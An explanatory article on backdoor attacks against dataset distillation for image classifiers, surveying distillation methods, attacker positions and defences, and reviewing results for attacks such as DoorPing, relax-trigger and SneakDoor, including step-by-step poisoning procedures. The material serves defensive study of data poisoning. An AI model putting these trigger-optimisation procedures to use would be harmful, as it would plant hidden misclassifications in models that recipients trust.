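# Defences against backdoors introduced during dataset distillation: input filtering, data sanitisation and their limits

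## How does dataset distillation work, and where can a backdoor enter it?

Dataset distillation, also known as dataset condensation, is a machine-learning technique for compressing a large training set into a very small synthetic one. A model trained on the small set should perform almost as well as one trained on the original. Most of the research concerns image classification, in which a model assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A few hundred images need less storage and bandwidth than tens of thousands, and training on them takes a fraction of the time. An organisation can also share a distilled dataset when it is unable or unwilling to share the raw records.

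A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by tampering with training data. A distilled dataset is also training data, and its recipient often can't see the original images or the process that produced it.

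The usual example of distillation uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark whose 50,000 training images are colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. The first distillation method, published by Wang and colleagues in 2018, compressed them into 100 synthetic images, ten for each class. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that a model trained on the synthetic images reached 64.6% accuracy on test images, against 84.8% for one trained on the full set. Early methods therefore fell well short of full-data accuracy, but newer ones do better. *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, a survey by Liu and Du (2025), reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one synthetic image per class rose from 28.3% for an early method to 58.6% for a recent one. The number of images per class, often 1, 10 or 50, is the standard measure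 of how much a method compresses the data.

Dataset distillation makes new images. It is easily confused with data selection, which keeps a subset of the real examples, and with knowledge distillation, which compresses a model by training a small network to imitate a large one. In the basic methods of dataset distillation, the images start as random noise and an algorithm adjusts their pixels. The result can look quite unlike a photograph. Because a synthetic image is not an altered copy of one particular real image, a defender who finds something odd in it cannot simply look up the source.

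### The two-level objective

The unknowns in distillation are the pixels of the synthetic images. Write $\mathcal{T}$ for the real training set, $\mathcal{S}$ for the synthetic one, $\theta$ for the parameters of a model and $\ell(\mathcal{T};\theta)$ for the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on the real data. The original formulation is then

$$\mathcal{S}^{*}=\arg\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\big[\ell(\mathcal{T};\theta_K)\big],\qquad \theta_{k}=\theta_{k-1}-\alpha\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell(\mathcal{S};\theta_{k-1})$$

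The right-hand part is ordinary training, which starts from random parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $K$ small steps of size $\alpha$ to reduce the loss on the synthetic images. The left-hand part chooses the synthetic images so that the trained model has the lowest loss on the real data, averaged over many random starts. The problem is called bi-level because one optimisation sits inside another.

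The algorithm trains a new model on the current synthetic images, compares that model's behaviour on synthetic and real data, adjusts the synthetic pixels to improve the match, and repeats these steps. Liu and colleagues ran 400 rounds for one method and 1,000 for another. The methods differ mainly in what they compare.

Performance matching optimises the distillation objective directly. The algorithm trains a model on the synthetic images, computes its loss on real images, and works backwards through all the training steps to find how each synthetic pixel contributed to that loss. Wang and colleagues use this method. It is slow, and gradients passed back through many training steps tend to be noisy. Some later variants replace the inner network with kernel ridge regression, a simpler model whose best fit has an exact formula, so they don't need an inner training loop.

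Gradient matching avoids the long chain. A gradient gives the direction in which a small change of the model's parameters changes the loss fastest, and training consists of following gradients downhill. The algorithm computes one gradient from real images and one from synthetic images at the same point in training, then adjusts the synthetic pixels to reduce the distance between them:

$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0}\Big[\sum_{t} D\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(\mathcal{S};\theta_t),\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\mathcal{T};\theta_t)\big)\Big]$$

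If each training step on synthetic data resembles the corresponding step on real data, the two models should end up with similar parameters. According to Liu and Du, the weakness is that matching single steps may miss dependencies that build up over a whole training run.

Distribution matching drops the inner training altogether. The algorithm passes real and synthetic images through a network with random parameters, which turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. It then makes the average features agree. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SNEAKDOOR*, state the usual form, here without the image augmentation that the full version applies to both sets:

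$$\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,\Big\|\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i}\psi_\theta(x_i)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{j}\psi_\theta(s_j)\Big\|^2$$

Here $\psi_\theta$ is the random network, $x_i$ a real image and $s_j$ a synthetic one. The method is popular because it takes little compute, but according to Liu and Du, it often achieves lower accuracy than gradient matching on large datasets.

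Trajectory matching trains models on the real data and saves their parameters throughout training. It then adjusts the synthetic images until a model trained on them passes through similar parameter values. Matching over many steps gives better accuracy than early gradient matching (65.3% against 44.9% on CIFAR-10 at ten images per class, in the survey's comparison), but it requires a lot of computation and memory.

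All four families use the real data as the reference, and nothing in their objectives separates clean images from tampered ones. This is clearest in distribution matching. If a tenth of the real images in a class carry a trigger, those images contribute a tenth of the average features that the synthetic images must reproduce. An algorithm that matches this average closely will carry over some of the trigger's influence, even if the person running the distillation is not malicious. How much survives has to be measured experimentally.

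### Methods for larger datasets

Bi-level methods scale badly. *Accelerating Large-Scale Dataset Distillation via Exploration-Exploitation Optimization* (2026) reports that the most common ones take days of computing even for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Much recent work targets ImageNet-1K, which has over a million full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, and therefore uses different methods. *SAS* (2026) divides the field into non-generative methods, which optimise a set of images directly, and generative ones, which draw the images from a generative model. The non-generative methods include a recent "decoupled" group that separates optimisation, image generation and supervision.

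Much of the decoupled work follows SRe2L (Squeeze, Recover and Relabel). The distiller first trains an ordinary network on the full real dataset. Next, it optimises synthetic images so that the network classifies them correctly and the statistics they produce inside the network match those stored during training. Finally, the network gives each image a soft label, which is a probability for every class rather than a single label such as "cat". Soft labels raise accuracy a good deal, but on large datasets they can take more than 30 times the storage of the images. Decoupled methods can also require a lot of computation. EDC, a later method in the same line, needs over 200 GPU hours to distil ImageNet-1K at 50 images per class.

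Generative methods often rely on diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. The distiller steers or fine-tunes the model to produce useful training data. According to *Difficulty-guided Sampling* (2026), this separates distillation from image generation, so the distilled dataset can vary in size and enlarging it takes little extra computation. The categories overlap. *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation* (2025) places Minimax, which fine-tunes a diffusion model, among the decoupled methods because it scales to large datasets. In Liu and Du's survey, D4M, a diffusion-based method, reaches 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet-1K at 100 images per class.

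In the decoupled design, a network trained on the real data shapes the synthetic images and then labels them. If poisoned examples have given that network a backdoor, the backdoor could in principle reach the distilled dataset through the labels as well as the pixels. This is an inference from the design; the attack experiments that Liu and colleagues ran in 2023 covered only performance matching and gradient matching, on images of 32 by 32 pixels.

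### What a backdoor is and how to measure one

Suppose an attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at random, paints a two-by-two-pixel white square in the lower right corner of each, and changes all 500 labels to "airplane". The square is the trigger, airplane is the target class, and the 500 images are poisoned examples. A model trained on the whole set still learns to recognise cats and trucks, since 99% of the images are unchanged. It also learns to associate a white square in that corner with the airplane class. If the attacker later adds the square to a photograph of a truck, the model classifies the truck as an airplane.

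Formally, the attacker replaces an image $x$ with $x\cdot(1-m)+t\cdot m$, where $t$ is the trigger pattern and $m$ is a mask that equals one where the trigger goes and zero elsewhere. The patch in the example covers 4 of 1,024 pixels. Other triggers are faint overlays across the whole image, and some attacks compute a different overlay for each image.

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned, and it needs a stated denominator. In the example, it is 1% of the whole dataset. But about 450 of the 500 poisoned images came from other classes, so the airplane class has grown from 5,000 to roughly 5,450 images, and about 9% of them now carry the square. Liu and colleagues calculate the rate over the whole dataset. For the SneakDoor attack, Yang and colleagues calculate it relative to the number of clean images in the target class, so 1% on CIFAR-10 would mean only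 50 poisoned images. On a balanced ten-class dataset, the same number of poisoned images gives a rate ten times higher under the second convention.

Two scores describe the outcome. Yang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *InkDrop*, a second attack from the same group, write them as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N_p}\sum_{i=1}^{N_p}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_i+\Delta)=\tau\big),\qquad \mathrm{CTA}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i=1}^{N_c}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_i)=y_i\big)$$

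The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of $N_p$ test inputs with the trigger $\Delta$ that the model $f$ assigns to the target class $\tau$. If the target class is "airplane" and the model gives that label to 950 of 1,000 test images with the trigger, the ASR is 0.95. The clean test accuracy (CTA) is the share of $N_c$ ordinary test inputs that the model assigns to their true class $y_i$. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ equals one when the statement in brackets holds and zero otherwise. An attacker wants a high ASR and a CTA close to that of a clean model, while a defender wants to lower the ASR without losing much CTA.

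Neither ASR nor CTA means much alone. Models that Liu and colleagues trained on clean distilled data had ASRs between 0.042 and 0.120, because a ten-class model will put some stamped images in the target class anyway. Values near 0.1 therefore indicate no working backdoor. A model that has collapsed and labels every image "airplane" has a perfect ASR if that is the target class. One of their AlexNets (a standard image network), trained on a distilled version of the STL10 image set, came close to this, with an ASR of 1.000 and a CTA of 0.120, which is too low for practical use.

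### Four places for an attacker to stand

Which defences make sense depends on who is dishonest and what that party controls. The two main cases are an honest distiller working on poisoned data and a dishonest distiller. The literature often conflates them because the same doctored image can appear in both. Attacks can also occur after distillation or be spread across many participants.

Large training sets come from many sources, and a **contributor of raw data** may slip in poisoned images. The contributor does not control the distillation algorithm or see what happens afterwards. The distiller is honest, has the raw data, and runs the process on its own machines. This case is the easiest to defend against, because the distiller has a reason to look for the poisoned images and can examine the files before distillation starts.

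A backdoor can enter through a dishonest distillation service, which is the threat Liu and colleagues describe. A customer either uploads a dataset and pays the service to distil it, or buys a ready-made distilled dataset to avoid the cost of the full one. In both cases, the attacker controls the distillation process but not how the customer later trains a model. The attack hardly differs between the two cases, but the customer's position differs a lot, because a customer who uploaded the data still has the originals and can compare results against them or repeat the distillation, while a buyer has only the synthetic images.

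Yang and colleagues make much the same assumptions in both InkDrop and SneakDoor. The data provider has full access to the original data and complete control over distillation, and the recipient trusts the result as a substitute for the original. Both attacks poison real images before the final distillation. In SneakDoor, the attacker distils the data once and uses the result to find two classes that a model easily confuses. The attacker then trains a generator to make faint triggers that push images of one class towards the other, mixes the triggered images into the target class and distils that class again. A filter might detect the poison in those mixed images, but it would have to run on the attacker's computer, and the attacker has no reason to run it.

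**A third party can add a backdoor to the finished dataset in transit.** *Dark Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a more plausible threat than sabotage by data owners, who are unlikely to damage their own product. The attacker intercepts an honest distilled dataset, plants a backdoor and passes it on, without needing the raw data or knowledge of the distillation method. This ranking is debatable, since a paid service has different motives from a data owner. However, nothing the owner did earlier can stop an attack made in transit.

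Stamping a trigger onto images after distillation works poorly. Liu and colleagues tried this standard method on a distilled CIFAR-10 dataset of 100 synthetic images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, only one image carried the trigger, and the resulting model had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.152 and a clean test accuracy (CTA) of 0.405. Poisoning more images would make the tampering easier to spot, since anyone can look through 100 images by eye. An attacker who tampers after distillation therefore has to optimise the changes rather than stamp on a patch.

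A backdoor can enter through a malicious client in federated distillation, where several parties distil their data without pooling it. In *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (Arazzi, Cihangiroglu and colleagues, 2025), a central server sends a random synthetic dataset to all clients. Each client improves it by gradient matching against its private data and sends it back. The server merges the versions and repeats the process until the result converges. A malicious client can return a version containing a trigger. The server cannot examine the client's raw data, which the scheme is designed to keep private. It does receive a separate contribution from every client, and Arazzi and colleagues report that enough honest clients outweigh an attacker. In other federated schemes, each client distils its own data completely and sends the result once, so the server has a finished set from each client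 to inspect.

The table lists the checks a defender can still attempt in each position, whether or not they would succeed. Input filtering means scoring each example that enters distillation and rejecting those that look poisoned. Data sanitisation is broader and also includes repairing suspect examples. Run-time filtering happens after distillation and screens or alters the inputs sent to a trained model.

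| Attacker's position | Before distillation | During distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of raw data, honest distiller | Input filtering and other sanitisation of the raw images | Changes to the algorithm that limit the influence of suspect images | Inspection of the distilled images, tests on the trained model, run-time filtering |
| Dishonest service, customer supplied the data | Filtering is possible, but the service can add a trigger afterwards | None, unless the customer repeats the distillation independently | Inspection, model tests and run-time filtering, with the original data for comparison |
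| Dishonest service, customer bought the set | None | None | Inspection, model tests and run-time filtering, with whatever clean images the customer can find |
| Third party who alters the set in transit | The owner can filter, without effect on this attack | The owner can use a robust algorithm, without effect on this attack | Comparison with the owner's copy, then inspection, model tests and run-time filtering |
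| Client in federated distillation | Honest clients can filter their own data; nobody else can check the attacker's | The server can compare contributions and limit the weight of any one client | Inspection of the merged set, model tests, run-time filtering |

Input filtering is fully available only in the first row. In the other rows, the defender either lacks the data or filters it too early to catch the backdoor. The defender can run checks after distillation in every row, but by then has the least material to inspect, only a few synthetic images per class and a model trained on them.

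### NaiveAttack and DoorPing

Liu and colleagues built two attacks that most later work on the subject uses for comparison. Both use a two-by-two-pixel patch in the lower right corner of the image.

In NaiveAttack, the attacker stamps a fixed white patch on some of the original images, changes their labels to the target class, and runs an unmodified distillation algorithm on the result. Liu and colleagues present it as an attack by a dishonest distillation service. But the procedure needs no control over the algorithm, so someone who contributes raw data could attempt the same thing with the images they supply. NaiveAttack is therefore the natural test case for an honest distiller working with a contaminated dataset. Its results are uneven because distillation often fails to preserve a fixed patch.

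DoorPing is the authors' answer to that failure. The attacker moves the poisoning inside the distillation loop and adapts the trigger as the synthetic images change. Each round runs as follows:

1. Train a fresh model on the current synthetic images, as in normal distillation.
2. Select one neuron in the layer just before the model's output, by the size of the weights attached to it.
3. Adjust the pixels of the trigger to drive that neuron's activation towards ten times its present value, for at most 10,000 steps.
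4. Stamp the adjusted trigger on a random 1% of the real images and give them the target label.
5. Update the synthetic images against this poisoned copy of the data, then start the next round.

The fourth step matters most for defence. The poisoned images exist only within the loop, and a new batch with a new trigger replaces them in every round. A customer can filter a dataset with the best tool available, upload clean data, and still receive a backdoored result, because the original data contains no trigger for the filter to detect.

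Liu and colleagues tested DoorPing on two distillation methods (performance matching and gradient matching), two network architectures and four image datasets, and repeated each of the sixteen combinations ten times. They poisoned 1% of the whole dataset, and the distilled datasets had ten images per class. The mean ASR was above 0.95 in fourteen combinations, and 1.000 or very near it in most of those. The other two combinations both used gradient matching with AlexNet, and their mean ASR was 0.811 on STL10 and 0.693 on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. Their results also varied between runs, with standard deviations of 0.146 and 0.177, and both means rose to 1.000 at a higher poisoning rate.

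The backdoor reduced accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, with performance matching and AlexNet, the CTA was 0.649 for the clean model and 0.635 for the backdoored one. Some of the models were inaccurate even without a backdoor, though. Gradient matching with a small convolutional network (ConvNet) on SVHN gave an ASR of 1.000 and a CTA of 0.203, and the paper reports that clean models were about as accurate as backdoored ones across its settings. A perfect attack on a digit classifier that is wrong four times out of five shows that the mechanism works, but it is weak evidence that the attack would work on a distilled dataset anyone would want to use.

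Heavy compression can weaken a backdoor, depending on the distillation method. With gradient matching and one image per class, DoorPing's attack success rate (ASR) fell to between 0.091 and 0.284, in several cases no better than chance. With performance matching, the ASR was at least 0.997 even at one image per class. At 50 images per class, every combination exceeded 0.86. The ASR also stayed above 0.9 on CIFAR-100, so having more classes did not stop the attack.

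Liu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor survives when the recipient trains a different kind of network from the one the distiller used, and found that it depends on the distillation method. Data distilled by gradient matching with the ConvNet gave an ASR of 1.000 on both AlexNet and VGG11, another standard network, for all four datasets. Data distilled by performance matching transferred the backdoor unreliably, but most of it transferred the intended classification task just as badly, so the resulting models were not usable as classifiers.

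DoorPing's trigger changes from round to round, but old versions keep working. On CIFAR-10, triggers from the tenth round reached an ASR of 1.000 against a model trained on the images from round 400. The attacker therefore has many usable triggers, and a defence that finds or removes one pattern leaves the others in place. The trigger may also be hard to see. Liu and colleagues, judging from example pictures, say a human inspector could not recognise it in the distilled images. Yang and colleagues disagree, and say that earlier attacks, including DoorPing, leave visible artefacts in the synthetic images or in the triggered test inputs. However, they had some interest in saying this because they were introducing a stealthier attack.

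## Does distillation by itself remove a backdoor?

Distillation by itself does not reliably remove a backdoor. In experiments, it weakens some triggers until they are useless, but others survive almost undamaged, and the attacker can choose one that survives. Some loss is expected because a hundred synthetic images cannot hold everything in 50,000 photographs, and a small white square on 1% of those photographs seems like the sort of detail that compression would lose. Because that loss is not reliable, an honest distiller working with contaminated data still needs other defences.

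### Where the claim comes from

The strongest wording of the claim is in the abstract of *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks on Dataset Distillation* (Chung, Chou and colleagues, 2023), which says recent studies have shown distillation's "ability to counteract backdoor risks present in original training samples". The abstract doesn't name these studies. The body of the paper cites only one work on backdoors under distillation, by Liu and colleagues, and makes the more modest claim that distillation can dilute a badly designed trigger.

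Liu and colleagues hypothesised that NaiveAttack often fails because distillation compresses information and the algorithm may treat part of the backdoor signal as noise. They did not propose distillation as a defence. Yang and colleagues similarly say in SneakDoor that a uniform trigger degrades during distillation, and in InkDrop that subtle changes may also degrade. The survey by Liu and Du instead emphasises triggers that still work after distillation.

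As far as these citations show, the claim that distillation removes backdoors rests mostly on NaiveAttack's failures. The three groups that repeat it were all introducing stronger attacks, and they argued for a new trigger partly by pointing to the weakness of earlier ones. None of them set out to measure how well distillation cleans a dataset.

### NaiveAttack's uneven results

Liu and colleagues stamped a two-by-two patch on 1% of the images in the whole dataset, then distilled the dataset to ten images per class. The table gives the mean attack success rate (ASR) over ten runs. Values near 0.1 again mean no working backdoor. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and "original method" means Wang and colleagues' performance matching.

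| Distillation method and network | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method, AlexNet | 0.103 | 0.692 | 0.123 | 0.797 |
| Original method, ConvNet | 0.126 | 0.105 | 0.136 | 0.712 |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 0.118 | 0.133 | 0.098 | 0.333 |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.430 |

Eleven of the sixteen ASR values lie between 0.093 and 0.136. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the trigger survived to some degree in every row, although the two gradient-matching results varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 0.270 and 0.187). It also survived once on CIFAR-10, with the original method and AlexNet. Replacing AlexNet with the ConvNet, with the same data and method, cut the ASR from 0.692 to 0.105, a drop that a distiller would have had no obvious way to predict.

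The number of synthetic images matters too. With gradient matching and the ConvNet on SVHN, the ASR was 0.090 at one image per class, 0.430 at ten and 0.851 at fifty. Clean test accuracy (CTA) rose with it, from 0.113 to 0.215 and then 0.480, so in this case heavy compression removed the backdoor along with most of what the model needed to read digits. On the other three datasets, however, gradient matching kept the ASR at or below 0.153 at fifty images per class. The Fashion-MNIST models in that group were reasonably accurate (CTA 0.828 with AlexNet), so distillation had weakened the trigger while keeping the useful information.

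This result depends heavily on patch size. On Fashion-MNIST, with the original method and AlexNet, the ASR was 0.103 for a two-by-two patch, 0.729 for three-by-three and 0.929 for four-by-four. The largest patch covers 16 of 1,024 pixels, and it reduced clean accuracy (CTA) from 0.867 to 0.809. An attacker could therefore make a failed attack strong by adding twelve pixels to the patch. Patch size mattered little on STL10, where no combination of method, network and patch size exceeded an ASR of 0.154, or with gradient matching on CIFAR-10, where the four-by-four patch reached at most 0.160.

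Poisoning more images also helps the attacker, but it may take a lot of them. On STL10, with the original method and AlexNet, the ASR stayed below 0.18 when between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset was poisoned, and reached 0.990 at 50%. Few contributors of raw data could supply half of a training set, so dilution did make the attack harder here. Even so, the distiller cannot tell from the outcome whether the attacker used the weak patch or a better one.

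These experiments compare against a model trained on clean distilled data, which shows whether a backdoor is present after distillation. Measuring how much of the backdoor distillation removed would also require a model trained on the full poisoned dataset, with the same patch and poisoning rate.

### Why a larger trigger survives

Chung and colleagues tried to explain which triggers survive. They analysed kernel inducing points (KIP), a form of performance matching that replaces the inner network with kernel ridge regression. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that scores the similarity of two images. The model predicts a label by comparing a new image with each training image and combining their labels. For a synthetic set $\mathcal{S}$ with $n_{\mathcal{S}}$ images $X_{\mathcal{S}}$ and labels $Y_{\mathcal{S}}$, the prediction is

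$$f_{\mathcal{S}}(x)^{\top}=k(x,X_{\mathcal{S}})\,\big[k(X_{\mathcal{S}},X_{\mathcal{S}})+n_{\mathcal{S}}\lambda I\big]^{-1}Y_{\mathcal{S}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on complicated fits and $I$ is the identity matrix. Because the fit has an exact formula, its errors are open to mathematical analysis in a way that those of a deep network are not.

The attacker mixes $n_A$ clean images with $n_B$ triggered ones, for a total of $n$. Chung and colleagues split the distilled model's error into three parts.

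**Conflict loss** measures how far the clean and triggered examples contradict each other. Write $K$ for the matrix of similarities between all $n$ images and $Y$ for their labels. The conflict loss is the error that remains when the kernel model trains on the entire poisoned dataset, before any compression:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conflict}}=\frac{1}{n}\big\|\,Y-K(K+n\lambda I)^{-1}Y\,\big\|^{2}$$

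Suppose dogs are labelled 0 and cats 1 in the clean data, and these labels are swapped in the malicious data. No model can fit both datasets, so the conflict loss is large. A visible stamp on the malicious pictures reduces the conflict, because the model can apply one rule to stamped pictures and another to the rest.

**Projection loss** measures what compression itself costs. Let $f_{\tilde D}$ be the model trained on the whole poisoned dataset $\tilde D$. The projection loss is the smallest average gap between its predictions and those of a model trained on only a few synthetic images:

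$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{project}}=\min_{\mathcal{S}}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\tilde D}\big\|f_{\mathcal{S}}(x)-f_{\tilde D}(x)\big\|^{2}$$

The paper compares this with writing a 100-word abstract of a 10,000-word article, which loses little if the article is simple and a lot if it is complicated. Of the three terms, this one is closest to the everyday idea that distillation removes a backdoor by compressing the data.

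The **generalisation gap** is the difference between the model's error on the examples in the dataset and its error on new examples of the same kind. For the attacker, the new examples are triggered test images. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is no larger than

$$2\hat{\mathfrak{R}}+3L\,\Gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak{R}}$ measures how flexible the class of models is, $L$ limits how fast the loss can change, and $N$ is the number of examples of that kind. The important term is $\Gamma$, an upper limit on the distance between any two examples. A stamp makes all triggered images identical in the pixels it covers, so a larger stamp makes them more alike and shrinks $\Gamma$. A model that has learned to handle some of them is then likely to handle the others.

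Chung and colleagues then combine the three parts. For triggered images, they bound the error by

$$\frac{n_A+n_B}{n_B}\,\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{project}}+\mathcal{L}_{\text{conflict}}\big)+\text{generalisation gap}$$

The analysis covers only kernel-based distillation with squared loss, and it doesn't automatically extend to gradient matching, distribution matching or deep networks. The bound also multiplies the first two losses by one divided by the poisoning rate. If 1% of the images carry the trigger, that factor is 100, so the bound is informative only when those losses are tiny.

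The bounds are also of little use to a defender, because they are upper bounds on the attacker's error. The attack must work when the bound is small, but it may also work when the bound is large. To certify that distillation had removed a backdoor, a defender would need a lower bound on the attacker's error, which the theory does not provide.

The three terms also help with the question of whether distillation discards label noise (examples with the wrong label). A backdoor should behave differently from random label noise, even though NaiveAttack also gives images the wrong label. A model can fit 500 random wrong labels only by memorising 500 separate exceptions, and a hundred synthetic images have little room for those. But if 500 images carry the same square and the same wrong label, one short rule covers them all. A distillation method could therefore suppress random label errors and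 still preserve a backdoor, so success against label noise would be poor evidence of safety against triggers. This is an inference from the definitions, since Chung and colleagues tested triggers and not random label errors.

### Simple-trigger and the all-white image

Simple-trigger, the first attack that Chung and colleagues derive from the theory, enlarges the white patch until it covers the whole image. The attacker poisons the data before distillation and runs KIP unmodified, so the attack is NaiveAttack with a different distillation method and a larger patch. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 distilled to 100 synthetic images. The last column is for a ResNet, a common deep network, trained on the same kind of distilled data in place of the kernel model.

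| Patch size | ASR, kernel model | CTA, kernel model | ASR, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 0.657 | 0.418 | 0.140 |
| 4×4 | 0.906 | 0.415 | 0.253 |
| 8×8 | 0.983 | 0.415 | 0.134 |
| 16×16 | 0.999 | 0.416 | 0.813 |
| 32×32 | 1.000 | 0.417 | 1.000 |

With the kernel model, the ASR rises steadily with patch size, and accuracy hardly moves (it was 0.426 with no trigger). This experiment did not reproduce the trade-off between trigger size and accuracy that Liu and colleagues had reported. The pattern was the same on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign images in 43 classes, where the ASR was 0.741 for the smallest patch and 1.000 for the largest. Even the smallest patch did far better with KIP than it usually did with gradient matching. Part of that difference may come from the amount of poison, but the paper gives no figure for the mixing ratio.

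The ResNet column is closer to what a real recipient would see. Small patches that worked on the kernel model mostly stopped working on the ResNets. But the ResNets were poor classifiers, with a CTA between 0.23 and 0.29, so some of this protection again came from data that transferred badly overall.

In the bottom row of the table, an opaque 32-by-32 white patch replaces the entire picture, so every triggered test image is the same blank white square. An ASR of 1.000 here means only that the model assigns a blank square to the target class, and any single model must score either 0 or 1. This fits the theory's exact prediction that $\Gamma$ falls to zero, but it has almost no practical meaning as an attack, because nothing of the truck or the traffic sign is left to misclassify. Patches of intermediate size are better evidence. A 16-by-16 patch, for example, covers a quarter of the image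 and leaves the rest recognisable.

### Relax-trigger

The second attack, relax-trigger, keeps the picture visible. It blends a full-size pattern into the image at 30% opacity. The triggered images now differ from one another almost as much as before. By the blending formula, distances between them shrink only to 70% of their original size (the paper gives 30%, which appears to be a slip). The generalisation gap no longer collapses, so the attacker has to reduce the other two losses by optimising the pattern:

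1. Distil the clean data with KIP and keep the resulting synthetic images fixed.
2. Draw a batch of clean images, and stamp the current pattern on a second, separate batch.
3. Compute the conflict loss for the mixture, and estimate the projection loss by checking how well the fixed synthetic images can represent it.
4. Adjust the pattern to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses, and repeat from the second step.

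Unlike DoorPing, relax-trigger needs only one optimisation, because the synthetic images are fixed. This optimisation finishes before distillation of the poisoned data begins. It searches for a pattern that lets the poisoned dataset be compressed into nearly the same synthetic images as the clean one.

On CIFAR-10 with 100 synthetic images, relax-trigger reached an ASR of 1.000 with a CTA of 0.417. A plain white overlay at the same opacity reached 0.759. On GTSRB with 430 synthetic images, the figures were 0.953 and 0.627. These two triggers also supply the comparison that was missing for NaiveAttack, because Chung and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on the poisoned data without distilling it:

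| Trigger at 30% opacity | CIFAR-10, no distillation | CIFAR-10, distilled | GTSRB, no distillation | GTSRB, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white overlay | 0.955 | 0.759 | 0.994 | 0.627 |
| Relax-trigger | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.953 |

Distillation lowered the attack success rate of the plain overlay by about 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 37 on GTSRB. It did not lower the optimised pattern's rate on CIFAR-10, and lowered it by under five points on GTSRB. The distilled figures come from the kernel model and the others from a convolutional network, so the change of model may account for some of the difference. Still, this is the most direct measurement of dilution in these papers, and it indicates that dilution occurs but mostly affects the unoptimised trigger.

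Some of the supporting experiments are weaker. On ten ImageNet classes, both attacks had an ASR of 1.000, but the CTA was only 0.15 to 0.17, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. A table on transfer between models lists a CTA of 0.96 for a convolutional network trained on 500 distilled CIFAR-10 images. The same kind of network reached about 0.70 when trained on the full dataset, so the 0.96 can hardly be ordinary test accuracy. When Chung and colleagues used a ResNet for retraining, with no defence in place, relax-trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.421 with 100 synthetic images and 0.909 with 500. Later sections cover the eight defences they tested against the two attacks.

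DoorPing requires the attacker to control the distillation process. Relax-trigger requires clean data to optimise the trigger against and a way to get stamped images into the training set, which the distiller then processes with an ordinary algorithm. A contributor of raw data who has a similar dataset of their own could plausibly meet both requirements, although the Relax-trigger paper does not test an attacker who sees only part of the data.

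### Other distillation methods

In the paper that introduced SneakDoor, Yang and colleagues re-tested these attacks against four distillation methods at 50 images per class. IDM improves on distribution matching by updating its feature network during distillation, using stronger image augmentation and balancing the classes. DAM matches attention maps, which record the parts of an image a network responds to most. The ASRs on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

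| Distillation method | Simple-trigger | Relax-trigger | DoorPing | SneakDoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution matching | 0.590 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Gradient matching | 0.657 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| IDM | 0.142 | 0.522 | 0.165 | 0.975 |
| DAM | 0.674 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.979 |

The simple-trigger in this comparison cannot be the opaque full-size one, which would score 0 or 1 in each run and so could not average 0.590 with a standard deviation of 0.012. Whichever version it was, it failed almost completely on STL10 and SVHN, with an ASR of about 0.1 for all four methods.

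IDM provides the strongest support for the claim that distillation removes backdoors. It nearly eliminated DoorPing on CIFAR-10 and halved relax-trigger's success rate, and its models had the highest clean test accuracy (CTA) in the comparison, at about 0.65. So distillation can remove a backdoor while keeping the useful information. But IDM did not protect consistently, as relax-trigger's success rate reached 0.954 on STL10 and 0.941 on Tiny-ImageNet.

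DoorPing did much worse in Yang and colleagues' tests than Liu and colleagues had reported. Its ASR was below 0.4 in seven of the sixteen combinations on CIFAR-10, STL10, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. For gradient matching on STL10 at 50 images per class, Liu and colleagues had measured 0.998 with the ConvNet, while Yang and colleagues measured 0.227. One possible reason is image size, since the original experiments shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels and a two-by-two patch fills less of a larger picture. Attacks also commonly do worse in papers that introduce a rival attack. In either case, an ASR published for one pipeline is weak evidence of how well the attack will work in another.

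SneakDoor's ASR was at least 0.973 in all sixteen combinations, which appears to contradict the idea that distillation erases faint triggers. However, some of this success may come from the faint pattern itself rather than from a backdoor that survived distillation. Before any poisoning takes place, the attacker trains SneakDoor's trigger generator to fool a model that has learned from clean distilled data, and patterns trained this way can also fool other models that have no backdoor. Testing the same triggers on models trained on a clean distilled dataset would separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack needs a relatively high poisoning rate to work best.

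All the methods in these experiments produce distilled images by optimising pixels. Methods that assemble them from crops of real photographs could behave quite differently, because a crop that contains a patch carries the patch over intact. Survival would then depend on how the method selects its crops. If it prefers those that a trained network classifies with high confidence, and that network has itself learned the backdoor, it might even favour the poisoned ones. (Pixel optimisation that starts from real images runs a related risk, which a later section covers.)

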